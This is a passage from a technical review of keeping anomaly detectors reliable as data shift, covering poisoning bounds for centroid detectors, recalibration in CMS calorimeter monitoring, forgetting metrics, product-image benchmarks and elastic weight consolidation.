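Added attack readings did the most damage, especially to detectors that compare each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data. This makes sense because one attack reading in the training set gives every similar attack a close neighbour. Detectors that summarise all the data at once were more stable, including one based on principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. The two neural detectors, both autoencoders, were in between. Performance on clean data did not predict robustness, so an operator can't use ordinary test results to choose a robust detector.

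For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided individual readings at random between training and testing, so readings from the same attack could land in both. That probably exaggerates the harm to the nearest-neighbour methods. But they may have understated the harm in deployment by setting every threshold with clean, labelled data that included attacks. An operator who updates from an unlabelled stream has no such data and may also get the threshold wrong. The added noise had little effect, but it was only 15% as large as each variable's normal spread, so stronger corruption could be worse.

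In *Deep evolving semi-supervised anomaly detection*, Belham, Bhosale and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE on images in a series of updates, and reduced forgetting by replaying images it had generated. Detection improved as the share of unlabelled anomalies in each update rose to 20%, then got worse. The early improvement is unlikely to carry over to most detectors, because this VAE also received some labelled anomalies, and Belham and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled ones reinforced what it had learned from those. Results were poor overall. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.69 on handwritten digits, and joint training on pictures of clothing reached only 0.40, which is worse than chance.

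### Keeping faults out of an update

Training the detector only on inputs it already accepts keeps out sudden faults, but it also keeps out most of a sudden new normal. In the two-Gaussian example, the old detector accepts only readings below 3, which make up about 16% of the new normal data. These readings average about 2.5, while the true mean of the new normal is 4, so the update learns a distorted version of it.

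Other methods deal with anomalies in the data a detector learns from. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that most robust detectors need to be given the share of anomalies in the training data, which a security team can't know. Its method identifies suspicious examples from how a deep network learns during training, and removes them before training the final detector. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) instead corrects a detector already trained on contaminated data. The method in *When Normality Shifts* (2026) adapts a deployed detector only to inputs whose risk seems acceptable, since adapting to every input would mean adapting to anomalies too.

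Without labels, all such methods have to assume something about how faults differ from normal data, for instance that faults are rarer or harder to learn. This is reasonable for scattered defects, but less so for a scratched lens, which affects every photograph, or for the first few examples of a new product, which are rare but normal. In those cases a person still has to look at the data.

### Slow poisoning

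A filter can also fail when the change comes in small steps. An attacker can send inputs that are unusual but still acceptable to the detector, so that each update shifts what it accepts as normal slightly towards something harmful. Security researchers call this poisoning. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far poisoning can shift a very simple detector. The detector keeps the average of its training points, flags anything more than a fixed radius from that average, and learns from the points it accepts.

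The bounds below give how far, in radii, an attacker can move the centre after sending i points, where n is the number of points in the initial training set or the fixed window. The last two bounds apply to the average displacement.

| Conditions | Greatest displacement |
|---|---|
| Detector remembers all data | ln(1 + i/n) |
| Detector keeps a fixed window of n points | i/n |
| Fixed window, attacker supplies a share ν of the data | ν/(1 − ν) |
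| As above, and updates stop if the false alarm rate exceeds α | (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)) |

With unlimited memory, each new point counts for less than the one before, so the centre moves more and more slowly. Moving it by three radii takes at least 19n points, whereas 3n are enough with a fixed window. This protects the detector but reduces its plasticity, because it also adapts more and more slowly to real changes.

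Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. Normal points keep pulling the centre back, and eventually their pull balances the attacker's. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The third bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal points. In practice, a displaced centre starts to exclude some of them, which raises the attacker's share of what remains. The false alarm limit restricts this effect, and with a limit of 0.5%, the displacement rises only to 0.058 radii.

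Kloft and Laskov compared these bounds with real web traffic and 20 classes of attack. They calculated that attackers would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They simulated one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, and it failed at 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, so the bounds are quite tight.

They advise holding back incoming data, for example for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate, and then updating. If the rate is too high, the operator restores a safe version and switches updates off.

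The proof assumes that the real normal data do not change. When they do, false alarms also rise, so this defence would stop updates just when the detector needs updating. Somebody then has to decide whether the cause is an attack or a new normal. The bound on the attacker's share also offers no protection against a single sensor that slowly fails, because that sensor supplies all of its own readings, so ν = 1 and the bound is infinite. Comparing each new version with the original certified one, as well as with its predecessor, would at least reveal small changes that have added up. None of these bounds covers an autoencoder, whose features change as it learns.

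### Correcting inputs and scores

Once the engineer is satisfied that the new data are normal, shifts with a known, measurable cause are the easiest to handle. Hits in the electromagnetic calorimeter increase roughly in proportion to the number of simultaneous proton collisions. The CMS ECAL Collaboration fits a line to this relationship and uses the fit to correct each map before passing it to the autoencoder. The engineer can also give the model the cause as an extra input. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* describes VAEs that take such inputs for accelerators whose operators often change the settings.

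Correcting the score can help even more, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In the electromagnetic calorimeter, busy regions tend to produce larger errors, so the system divides each error by the usual number of hits in that place. It then multiplies consecutive error maps together, as described above. The collaboration tested this on the barrel with artificial dead towers, using a threshold that caught 99% of them. Without the two corrections, 51% of the towers flagged were good. The first correction lowered this to 49%, and both together to 4.1%. In the endcaps, where the number of hits varies more from place to place, the first correction accounted for most of the improvement.

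The live system needed further adjustments because the maps in service each contained only 100 to 150 collision events, compared with 500 in training, so the team added four maps together. The team reports that the system then found problems the existing monitoring had missed, but gives examples rather than error rates.

If the engineer doesn't know the cause of a shift or can't measure it, they can re-estimate the score from new data. One way is to measure the usual error on the new data and subtract it. In the two-Gaussian example, the old model predicts 0 and the new readings average 4, so the usual error is 4 and the corrected score is the distance from 4. The detector then accepts the new readings and flags the anomaly at −4. A worse way is to raise the threshold until the old model accepts the new readings, because the accepted range becomes −7 to 7 and the detector also accepts the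 anomaly.

The corrected score also flags 84% of the old data, just as naive fine-tuning did. Recalibration can therefore cause a detector to lose its performance on old data even though no weight has changed. But this loss is completely reversible, because the engineer can store the old mean and standard deviation and switch back to them at any time.

### The CMS hadron calorimeter

Julson and colleagues used real detector data to compare recalibration with retraining. The data were maps of the number of hits in each cell of the calorimeter's endcaps over periods of about 23 seconds. They came from six runs over 21 days in 2018 and 20 runs over 139 days in 2022.

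The model is a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of its input. Training hides a random half of the patches in each map, so the network can't succeed by copying. The calorimeter has up to seven layers, called depths. Particle showers look different at different depths, so the model first processes each depth separately, then relates the depths at each position to one another. It has about 300,000 weights, compared with 86 million in a common image model of the same general type.

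For every cell, the detector compares the model's recent errors with its usual errors:

Z = |Σ error − Tμ| / (σ√T)

The sum covers T consecutive periods, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cell's error on clean data. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √T, but a constant extra error b adds up to Tb. It therefore contributes √T·b/σ to Z, which grows with the length of the window. But a longer window makes brief faults harder to detect, and Julson and colleagues chose five periods, or about two minutes.

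A fixed threshold on Z produced too many false alarms on other runs. The detector instead divides all the Z-scores by the largest one and raises an alarm if the gap between the top two results exceeds 0.3. For example, top scores of 10 and 4 give a gap of 0.6 and an alarm, while 10 and 8 give a gap of 0.2 and no alarm.

With this rule, an outdated model tends to miss faults, because a broken cell no longer stands out when a shift raises the Z-scores of many cells at once. The rule also suits only the single-cell faults in this study. If a whole section lost power, many cells could have similar scores and the gap could be small. The study proposes looking for gaps further down the ranking, but doesn't test this.

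To create faults, Julson and colleagues chose a cell at random and multiplied its hits by a fixed factor. A factor of 0 gives a dead channel, 0.2 to 0.8 a degraded one, and 1.5 or 2 a "hot" one that records too much. They ran two models with different input scaling and counted an alarm from either, because one scaling was better at finding weak cells and the other at finding hot ones. On the 2018 run that supplied the training data, the pair raised no false alarms, found every dead channel and missed 3.3% of cells with a factor of 0.8.

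The results across the other conditions were as follows:

| Version | False alarms | Dead channels missed | Cells at 80% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, unchanged | 7.9% | 45.1% | 75.3% |
| Original pair, recalibrated for each run | 0.7% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| New pair for each run, old ones discarded | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.2% |
| Up to four pairs, not recalibrated | 28.3% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Up to four pairs, all recalibrated | 1.2% | 0% | 10.9% |

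Without recalibration, the original pair was close to useless, especially on the 2022 data. Running it on clean data from each new run and computing new values of μ and σ for every cell restored nearly all the lost performance. The loss was probably due in part to the section that had no power in 2018. Cells that record nothing give very regular errors, so their σ is tiny, and their Z-scores can become enormous once the power returns. Recomputing μ and σ corrects this directly.

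Training a new pair for each run added little over recalibrating the 2018 pair, missing 12.2% of the subtle faults compared with 13.7%. Both figures are well above the 3.3% from the original run, which suggests that the other runs were harder. The drop in false alarms from 0.7% to 0.3% is more useful, although the study gives no margins of error.

Recalibration depended on certified clean data from each new run. If a cell is already dead in those data, its μ reflects the fault, so the numerator of Z returns to about zero and the detector no longer flags the cell. The clean data also came from the same run as the test data. A live system has only the previous run's statistics when a new run begins, so it may do worse until experts certify some new data.

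### Whether to keep the older models

Julson and colleagues also combined models from different runs into an ensemble. They trained a new pair on each run and kept at most four pairs at a time, and the ensemble raised an alarm if any pair did. Without recalibration, it found every dead channel but raised a false alarm in 28.3% of normal cases. This is close to the 28% expected from four independent detectors that each raise false alarms 7.9% of the time (1 − 0.921⁴). The match may be partly luck, because most pairs in the ensemble were newer than the one that gave the 7.9% figure.

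Recalibrating every pair on the latest run reduced false alarms to 1.2%. Julson and colleagues conclude that the ensemble improves on the latest pair alone. The ensemble's miss rate is lower, but the gains are small in absolute terms, from 0.2% to zero for dead channels and from 12.2% to 10.9% for subtle faults. It also raises four times as many false alarms.

This trade-off looks worse when faults are rare. The recalibrated ensemble's reported precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about 99%, but about half the test cases were faulty. If one case in a thousand were faulty, the ensemble would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one, and the latest pair alone would raise about three. The ensemble makes sense if a missed fault can ruin data that cannot be recorded again and someone has time to check the alarms.

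The study did not test whether an updated system still works on earlier runs, so it provides evidence about adaptation but not forgetting. Some uses require only adaptation. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* describes a model that helps keep a beam at the right size and only has to reflect the machine's current state, so its operators can fine-tune it without worrying about past conditions.

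A factory that alternates between bottles and cables can't do this or use the same ensemble rule. A detector trained on bottles flags every cable, and vice versa, so the whole line would stop if an alarm from either detector were enough. In the two-Gaussian example, the old detector accepts −3 to 3 and the new one accepts 1 to 7. If one alarm is enough, the pair accepts only 1 to 3 and rejects about 84% of both kinds of normal data. If both must agree before raising an alarm, the pair accepts everything from −3 to 7, as the two-component mixture did. But a single detector that has learned a fault as normal can then suppress the alarm for all the others.

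## Measuring what an update gains and what it loses

Finding out what an update has lost, which the hadron calorimeter study did not attempt, takes a test on every task after every update.

### One table and its summaries

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, record results in a square table R, where R(i, j) is the performance on task j after the model finishes training on task i. Two tasks give a two-by-two table. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Joongwon Chae and colleagues trained three detectors on bottles and then on cables, and measured image AUROC, which uses one anomaly score per image.

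| Detector | Bottles, before cables | Bottles, after cables | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAD | 98.4% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| IUF | 99.5% | 93.9% | 58.3% |
| ReplayCAD | 100% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

*One-for-More* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CDAD, a diffusion model whose updates leave out the directions that matter most for old products. IUF penalises changes to the weights, and the method in *ReplayCAD* (2025) trains on generated pictures of old products.

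For T tasks, the usual summaries are:

- **Initial performance** on task j: R(j, j), the score just after the model learns the task.
- **Final average**: (1/T) Σ R(T, j), over all tasks.
- **Backward transfer**: 1/(T − 1) · Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over all tasks but the last. It is negative if later training did harm.
- **Forgetting measure**: 1/(T − 1) · Σ [max R(i, j) − R(T, j)], over the same tasks, where the maximum covers every update from j to T − 1.

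CDAD's final average here is 83.0% and its backward transfer is −9.3 points. With only two tasks, forgetting is backward transfer with the opposite sign, or 9.3 points.

IUF's AUROC of 58.3% on cables depends on a step in the released code that reverses the scores when doing so gives a better AUROC. Without the reversal, the figure is 41.7%. An operator with no labelled defects could not know that the scores needed reversing.

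Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed the forgetting measure because backward transfer uses only a task's first and last scores. In their example, accuracy on the first task rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while the model learns the second, then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. The loss is 0.2 from the first score but 0.3 from the peak, which the forgetting measure uses. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, so on small test sets the measure can be positive when nothing has changed.

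Chaudhry and colleagues also define intransigence, a failure of plasticity. It is the score that a model trained on all the data so far gets on a new task, minus the updated model's score right after training on that task. Metric names vary between papers. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses "backward transfer" for the plain average of scores on earlier tasks, so a model that forgets a great deal can still have a positive value.

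A little algebra links the first three summaries:

final average = initial average + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

A model that learns little therefore has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle, with no protection against forgetting. After one pass through each set, the final average was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08, so the initial average must have been about 0.61. With five passes, the final average was 0.43 and backward transfer was −0.40, implying an initial average of about 0.81. The network learned much more from the longer training but then forgot five times as much.

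### References for comparison

Naive fine-tuning shows how much a model forgets when nothing prevents it, and joint training shows how well the same model performs when trained on all the data at once. Bugarin and colleagues report both forgetting and the gap to joint training, and a detector can do well on one measure but poorly on the other. With replay, their STFPM detector forgot 14.8% but finished within 2% of joint training, while CFA improved on old products by 4.7% but finished 7.3% below joint training. CFA still located defects better, with a final pixel F1 of 0.53 against 0.48 for STFPM. The gap helps to judge the update method, but an operator choosing a detector also needs the final score.

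Joint training is not a strict upper bound, since it did worse than chance in Belham and colleagues' tests on pictures of clothing. It also needs the old data, so an engineer has to run it before deleting that data or rely on a public benchmark.

Comparing an updated model with a frozen one shows whether the update was worth making. *Continual-MEGA* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran ten existing detectors through a stream that started with 58 kinds of object and added 60 more in two steps. CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, scored 56.0% image AUROC without training on the stream. Four of the ten detectors finished the stream with lower scores than CLIP.

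### Low forgetting with weak detection

Chae and colleagues also ran CDAD and IUF on two standard collections of product photographs, MVTec AD and VisA, adding one product at a time. Besides image AUROC, they measured pixel average precision, which reflects how well a detector locates defects. This metric is the average share of flagged pixels that are defective as the threshold for flagging is lowered and the detector finds more of each defect.

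| Detector and data | Image AUROC, initial → final | Forgetting, points | Pixel precision, initial → final | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAD, MVTec AD | 91.66% → 63.34% | 30.34 | 52.97% → 16.39% | 39.20 |
| IUF, MVTec AD | 75.72% → 73.99% | 3.87 | 23.82% → 17.26% | 7.08 |
| CDAD, VisA | 84.93% → 55.65% | 32.56 | 31.16% → 7.22% | 26.11 |
| IUF, VisA | 57.93% → 59.84% | 0.48 | 3.86% → 3.33% | 0.79 |

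On VisA, IUF forgot far less than CDAD, but it located defects poorly from the start. CDAD was still about twice as good at locating them after losing most of its ability to do so. IUF's weakness would not be apparent from its final pixel AUROC on VisA, which was 84.3%. Almost all pixels are normal, so a detector can score a defect above most of them and still score thousands of normal pixels higher.

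The average of 0.48 points also combines large gains and losses that nearly cancel. Results got worse for five of the 11 older VisA products and improved for six. One type of macaroni rose from 51.8% to 65.2%, while candles fell from 85.9% to 76.8%. A candle factory therefore needs the table of results for each product, or at least the worst result in it.

CDAD's losses are surprising because Li and colleagues reported that it ranked first in 17 of 18 settings on these benchmarks. But that ranking only compares CDAD with the other methods tested, and one of their streams began with ten products at once, which left fewer updates to cause damage. The released code also differs from the paper, so Chae and colleagues built a version that follows the paper's formula. It finished at 62.74% on MVTec AD, about the same as the released code.

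### Where the final gap comes from

To explain a final difference, Chae and colleagues compare an updated detector with a preserved one, which stays fixed after it learns a product. They use DNE, a method that describes normal images by a Gaussian over a network's features. The updated version keeps training the network, while the preserved version freezes it and stores one Gaussian per product. For each product,

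final gap = G + D − Q

G, the initial gain, is the updated detector's first score minus the preserved detector's score when given the true product. D is the later change in the updated detector's score. Q is the change in the preserved detector's score when it has to select a Gaussian without being given the product, so a harmful selection error makes Q negative.

| Products | Initial gain, G | Later change, D | Selection, −Q | Final gap |
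|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, all 15 | +6.52 | −5.15 | +0.01 | +1.37 |
| MVTec AD, first 12 | +6.14 | −6.44 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| VisA, all 12 | −2.07 | −15.79 | 0.00 | −17.86 |

The values are points of image AUROC, averaged over three orders of arrival. On MVTec AD, the updated detector averaged 1.37 points higher, but only because the last three products arrived too late for the model to forget them. The gap ranged from −3.21 to +4.25 points depending on the order, so the average is weak evidence of an advantage. On VisA, the updated detector started behind and then lost much more. The values in the selection column are near zero even though the preserved detector picked the wrong Gaussian for about 9% of MVTec AD images.

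Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. With 15 MVTec AD products arriving one at a time, Chae and colleagues' updated DNE finished at 85.4%, while Weatherly and Lin's finished at 50.0%, which is chance. Weatherly and Lin trained only on normal images and suspect that DNE relies on artificial anomalies during training. This is plausible because their version trains a two-class classifier, which can succeed on normal images alone by labeling everything normal. In the same tests, IUF's forgetting was −6.6 points, apparently an improvement on old products, but its AUROC was only 50.8%.

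### When the threshold stops working

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update doubles or halves every score on an old product. A detector that flags scores above 6 could then raise more false alarms if the scores doubled, or miss more anomalies if they halved.

| Scores | Normal images | Defective images | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7, 9 | 100% | both defects |
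| Doubled | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 14, 18 | 100% | both defects, two normal images |
| Halved | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 3.5, 4.5 | 100% | nothing |

The forgetting measure, computed from AUROC, is zero in both cases. Recalibration would repair the damage only if someone notices it and has normal images of the old product.

The same problem arises when several products share a threshold, because an average of separate AUROCs doesn't measure how a normal bottle scores against a defective cable. When Chae and colleagues pooled the images of the three products in each task, the updated DNE's lead over the preserved version grew from 1.37 to 8.16 points. Much of the benefit of updating therefore came from making scores comparable across products.

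Weatherly and Lin's results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold it uses. Their method, DINOSaur, compares images with stored features from a frozen network. It had the best AUROC on MVTec AD, 96.8%, and caught 99.1% of defective images, but its accuracy was only 82.9%, so nearly all its errors must have been false alarms. About 28% of the images were normal on average across products, which means it must have flagged roughly 60% of the normal images, although the threshold was meant to flag 2.5%. The likely reason is that Weatherly and Lin set the threshold from scores on the training images, some of whose features were already in the detector's memory.

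An update test should report false alarms and missed defects for each old product at the threshold in use. An F1 score may not reflect performance at that threshold, because it may be calculated at whichever threshold makes it highest. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) describes choosing the threshold this way, which requires labelled anomalies that an operator may not have.

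The scoring procedure must also stay the same. In one of Chae and colleagues' comparisons, changing how they resized and smoothed the anomaly maps turned a 1.08-point loss in pixel precision into a 2.35-point gain, even though the underlying predictions were the same.

### Testing a model that generates

If the model also generates images, an engineer has to check their quality and how many belong to each task. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained image classifier called Inception turns real and generated images into feature vectors, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

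FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better. For a single variable, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

In the two-Gaussian example, the model after naive fine-tuning, N(4,1), has a distance of about 5.5 from an equal mix of old and new data. The single broad Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the mix, so its distance is zero, even though it fits poorly in the middle of the range. FID also needs many images, because Inception produces 2,048 features and a few hundred photographs give a poor estimate of their covariance. MVTec AD has only 60 to 391 training images per product.

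An updated model may still generate good images of the old products but generate them too rarely. Suppose a generator should produce bottles and cables equally often, but only 50 of 1,000 images show bottles. Those 50 may be flawless, so an FID computed only on bottles would not reveal the shortage. The engineer can detect it by sorting the generated images with a classifier trained before the old data became unavailable, then comparing each product's share with the intended share. The classifier needs a "neither" option, or blends of bottle and cable will count as one or the other. If the generator takes the product's name as an input, the engineer controls the shares and should instead check that each request yields the right product.

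### Product benchmarks and real drift

MVTec AD contains 15 kinds of object and texture, with 3,629 normal training images and 1,725 test images, according to *ReplayCAD*. VisA has 12 kinds of object, with 8,659 training images and 2,162 test images. About 73% of MVTec AD's test images are defective, a much higher share than in normal production. A detector that never raises an alarm would be 27% accurate on that test set, but 99.9% accurate on a production line where one item in a thousand is defective.

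Continual-MEGA combines these two with four other public collections and a new one of 30 kinds of object. Lee and colleagues photographed the new objects with ten phones and tablets, and deliberately damaged some of them. In the main test, a detector first learns 85 kinds and then 60 more, in steps of 5, 10 or 30. With steps of five, a detector called UCAD lost only 0.2 points of image AUROC to forgetting but finished at 67.1%. The best existing detector reached 80.5%, but its pixel precision was only 8.8%. Lee and colleagues think the low forgetting of methods designed for continual learning probably reflects poor detection from the start.

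Adding products is a poor model of gradual drift. Products such as bottles and cables are easy to tell apart, and Chae and colleagues could identify the right category for all 10,900 test images from a pool of 30. Their old products also never change in appearance. Photographs taken as a lamp ages don't fall into such distinct categories, and training on one period can improve results on neighbouring ones. In Weatherly and Lin's series of gradual colour changes, one detector's score on earlier steps rose by 4.3 points as training continued with replay.

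Some datasets come closer to real shifts. According to *RoBiS* (2025), MVTec AD 2 contains 8,004 images of eight products taken under several kinds of lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a detector on it. Under one change of lighting, the first version lost 5.1 points of image AUROC and 4.3 points on a measure of defect location, while the second lost 1.7 and 9.3. Which version held up better therefore depends on the measure used. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) uses AeBAD-S, a dataset of engine-blade photographs that has real shifts but only 521 training images.

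The streaming test in *The CLEAR Benchmark* uses images ordered in time, unlike tests that only vary the lighting. It evaluates the model on each new period's images before training on them, which suits a factory that only needs to handle next month's images. But the old test images then become training data, so CLEAR does not report backward transfer for this test.

### Testing old tasks after the data are gone

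A rehearsal-free method can be tested on a sealed test set, a small sample of old data that nobody uses for training, unless a law or licence requires that data to be deleted. In that case, the owner of the data can sometimes run the test. MVTec AD 2 similarly hides the labels for two of its three test subsets and uses a server to score the results that researchers submit, as *SuperADD* (2026) explains. A hospital could keep the images as well as the labels and return only the scores.

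Sealed tests become less reliable if engineers keep choosing whichever version scores best on them. Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 normal images and a true false alarm rate of 2.5%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a rise to 5% could easily go unnoticed.

Injected faults help if the old product is still in production but real defects are scarce. The engineer can add scratches to current photographs of normal bottles and count how many the detector finds. The result depends heavily on the faults chosen, as the calorimeter study found with dead and slightly weak cells. Artificial faults may also look different from real ones. *URA-Net* (2026) gives this as one reason part of its method misses some defective regions, and Bugarin and colleagues warn that detectors trained on synthetic anomalies generalise poorly to real ones. *ShiftSplit-AD* measures false alarms separately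 by altering only the normal test images.

If the product is no longer available and no photographs remain, the old generator can supply test images, but they cover only what it learned. Suppose 2% of last year's bottles were green and the generator never makes green ones. The updated detector could then flag every green bottle and still pass the test. The test is even less reliable if the update was trained on images from the same generator, because the detector has already been trained on the kind of images used to test it. Generating a new batch for the test avoids exact repeats of the training images, but the new batch has the same gaps.

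Before deleting the data, the engineer can estimate the size of this problem by running the old detector on both real and generated images. If it flags 2.5% of the real images but only 0.5% of the generated ones, later tests on generated images will probably understate false alarms too.

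## Limiting how far the weights move

Regularisation keeps a single set of weights, so the updated detector stays the same size and runs on the same hardware. Without the old data, however, it is difficult to work out which changes to the weights are harmless.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which replaces the loss on the missing old data with an approximation small enough to store.

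The derivation treats the weights θ as uncertain and considers how probable each setting is, given the data. If A is the old data and B the new, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign reversed, which the training program can compute. The second term contains everything the old data contribute, but for a neural network it has no usable exact form. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the approximation step by step:

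1. Training on the old data ended at weights θ_A, where log p(θ | A) has a local peak, so its slope there is zero.
2. Near the peak, −log p(θ | A) is therefore roughly ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A) plus a constant. H contains the second derivatives, or curvatures. This is the same as treating p(θ | A) as a Gaussian centred on θ_A.
3. H has an entry for every pair of weights, which is 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million weights. EWC replaces H with the Fisher information matrix and keeps only its diagonal, one value F_i per weight.

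The update then minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and the springs are stiffest for the weights that mattered most.

Fisher information measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a small change in a weight:

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²]

Here x comes from the old data and y from the model's own predictions for x. The formula needs only first derivatives, never gives a negative result, and approximates the curvature of the loss near a good minimum. A model of the inputs alone has no y, so the average is taken over inputs that the model generates. An engineer who has lost the old data could therefore estimate F from a deployed generator's own examples, although the estimate would leave out anything the generator never produces.

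In the two-Gaussian example, the variance is fixed at 1, so the Fisher information of the mean is also 1. With λ = 1, the penalty is ½μ², which equals the old loss apart from a constant, so EWC settles at a mean of 2, exactly as joint training does. The detector then accepts values from −1 to 5 and wrongly flags about 16% of both the old and the new data, because the model is too small to fit both tasks even with a perfect penalty.

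### Two weights, one stiff and one loose

EWC works best when the old task depends on some weights much more than others. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²), which has its minimum at (0, 0) and a curvature of 10 in a and 0.1 in b. The new loss is ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²), which has its minimum at (1, 1).

With λ = 1, EWC minimises the sum of the two. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 1/11 and b = 1/1.1.

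| Method | Weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Naive fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| EWC | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.083 | 0.42 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.63 | 0.42 |

EWC hardly moves a, because it penalizes changes to a heavily, but it moves b most of the way. The last row uses an equal penalty on both weights, tuned to reach the same new loss as EWC, and its old loss is nearly eight times as high.

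Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a network on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network retained the first task fairly well but couldn't learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned both.

The advantage disappears if both tasks depend on the same stiff weight. Suppose the new loss also has curvatures of 10 and 0.1, still around (1, 1). EWC stops at (0.5, 0.5), where both losses are 1.26. Raising λ to 10 lowers the old loss to 0.04 but raises the new one to 4.17. No value of λ can make both losses small, because no setting of these two weights does. A large network may have a good solution for both tasks elsewhere, but the quadratic approximation is only reliable near θ_A and may not lead training to it.

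Keeping only the diagonal causes a different failure. If the old loss is ½·10(a − b)², it depends only on the difference between the weights, so (1, 1) minimizes both the old and new losses. But EWC penalizes each weight separately with a curvature of 10, so it stops at (0.09, 0.09). This leaves the new loss at 0.83 without improving the old one.

With a third task, it also matters where the penalties are centred. Huszár shows that adding a separate penalty for each task, centred on the weights after that task, counts the earliest data twice, because the weights after task B already reflect task A. Suppose a single weight has optima at 0, 1 and 2 for three equally important tasks. EWC reaches 0.5 after the first two. After the third, separate penalties at 0 and 0.5 give 0.83, whereas one penalty at 0.5 with their combined strength gives 1, the correct average. The single penalty also needs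 no extra storage as tasks accumulate. But it keeps getting stronger, so the model adapts less and less, even if the oldest conditions never return.

### How to compute the importance values

Programs use different shortcuts to compute F. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five versions of the computation on small photographs split into five tasks of two classes each, with the task known at test time. Computing F exactly gave 84.9% accuracy, against 69.5% with no penalty. Exact computation on only 500 old examples gave 84.6%, and the cruder shortcuts gave between 83.3% and 83.8%. An engineer with little time before the old data must be deleted would therefore do better to use fewer examples than a rougher formula.

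The best λ varied much more than the accuracy. A popular shortcut combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so positive and negative values partly cancel. Averaging 128 unrelated gradients this way makes the result roughly 128 times too small. On a simpler test with handwritten digits, van de Ven found that this shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Copying λ from another paper is therefore unsafe unless the code is the same.

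Another common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the true labels instead of the model's predictions. It gives little weight to examples the model has learned well, because their gradients are small. An example whose correct class gets a probability of 99% counts about 1/2,500 as much as one at 50%. In an autoencoder trained on squared error, images the model already reconstructs well also count for little. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, a 2026 paper, addresses this in classifiers by reversing the sign of the network's raw outputs before computing F, so that confident predictions produce large gradients.

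Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, proposes a more general correction that divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient. The correction raised a pretrained image classifier's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). It made no real difference to a diffusion model of handwritten digits, whose denoising error was 0.0298 with the correction, 0.0296 with ordinary EWC, and 0.0676 without protection against forgetting.

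The correction may matter more if the old training data contained faults. Wiest trained a small two-class network on data with 5% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under EWC but only 5% after the correction. Undetected faults in an anomaly detector's training data often have large errors too, so much of what ordinary EWC protects may be the model's fit to those faults.

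### One direction in a diffusion model

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, argue that the diagonal is a particularly bad summary of a diffusion model. They propose a penalty that restricts a single direction, which can combine all the weights. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At high noise levels, the input x is almost pure noise. The best estimate of the direction in which the data become more probable is then close to γx, where γ is a number that depends only on the noise level.
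2. Suppose the trained network is roughly linear there and outputs Ax. Its loss on one input is then proportional to ½‖(A − γI)x‖².
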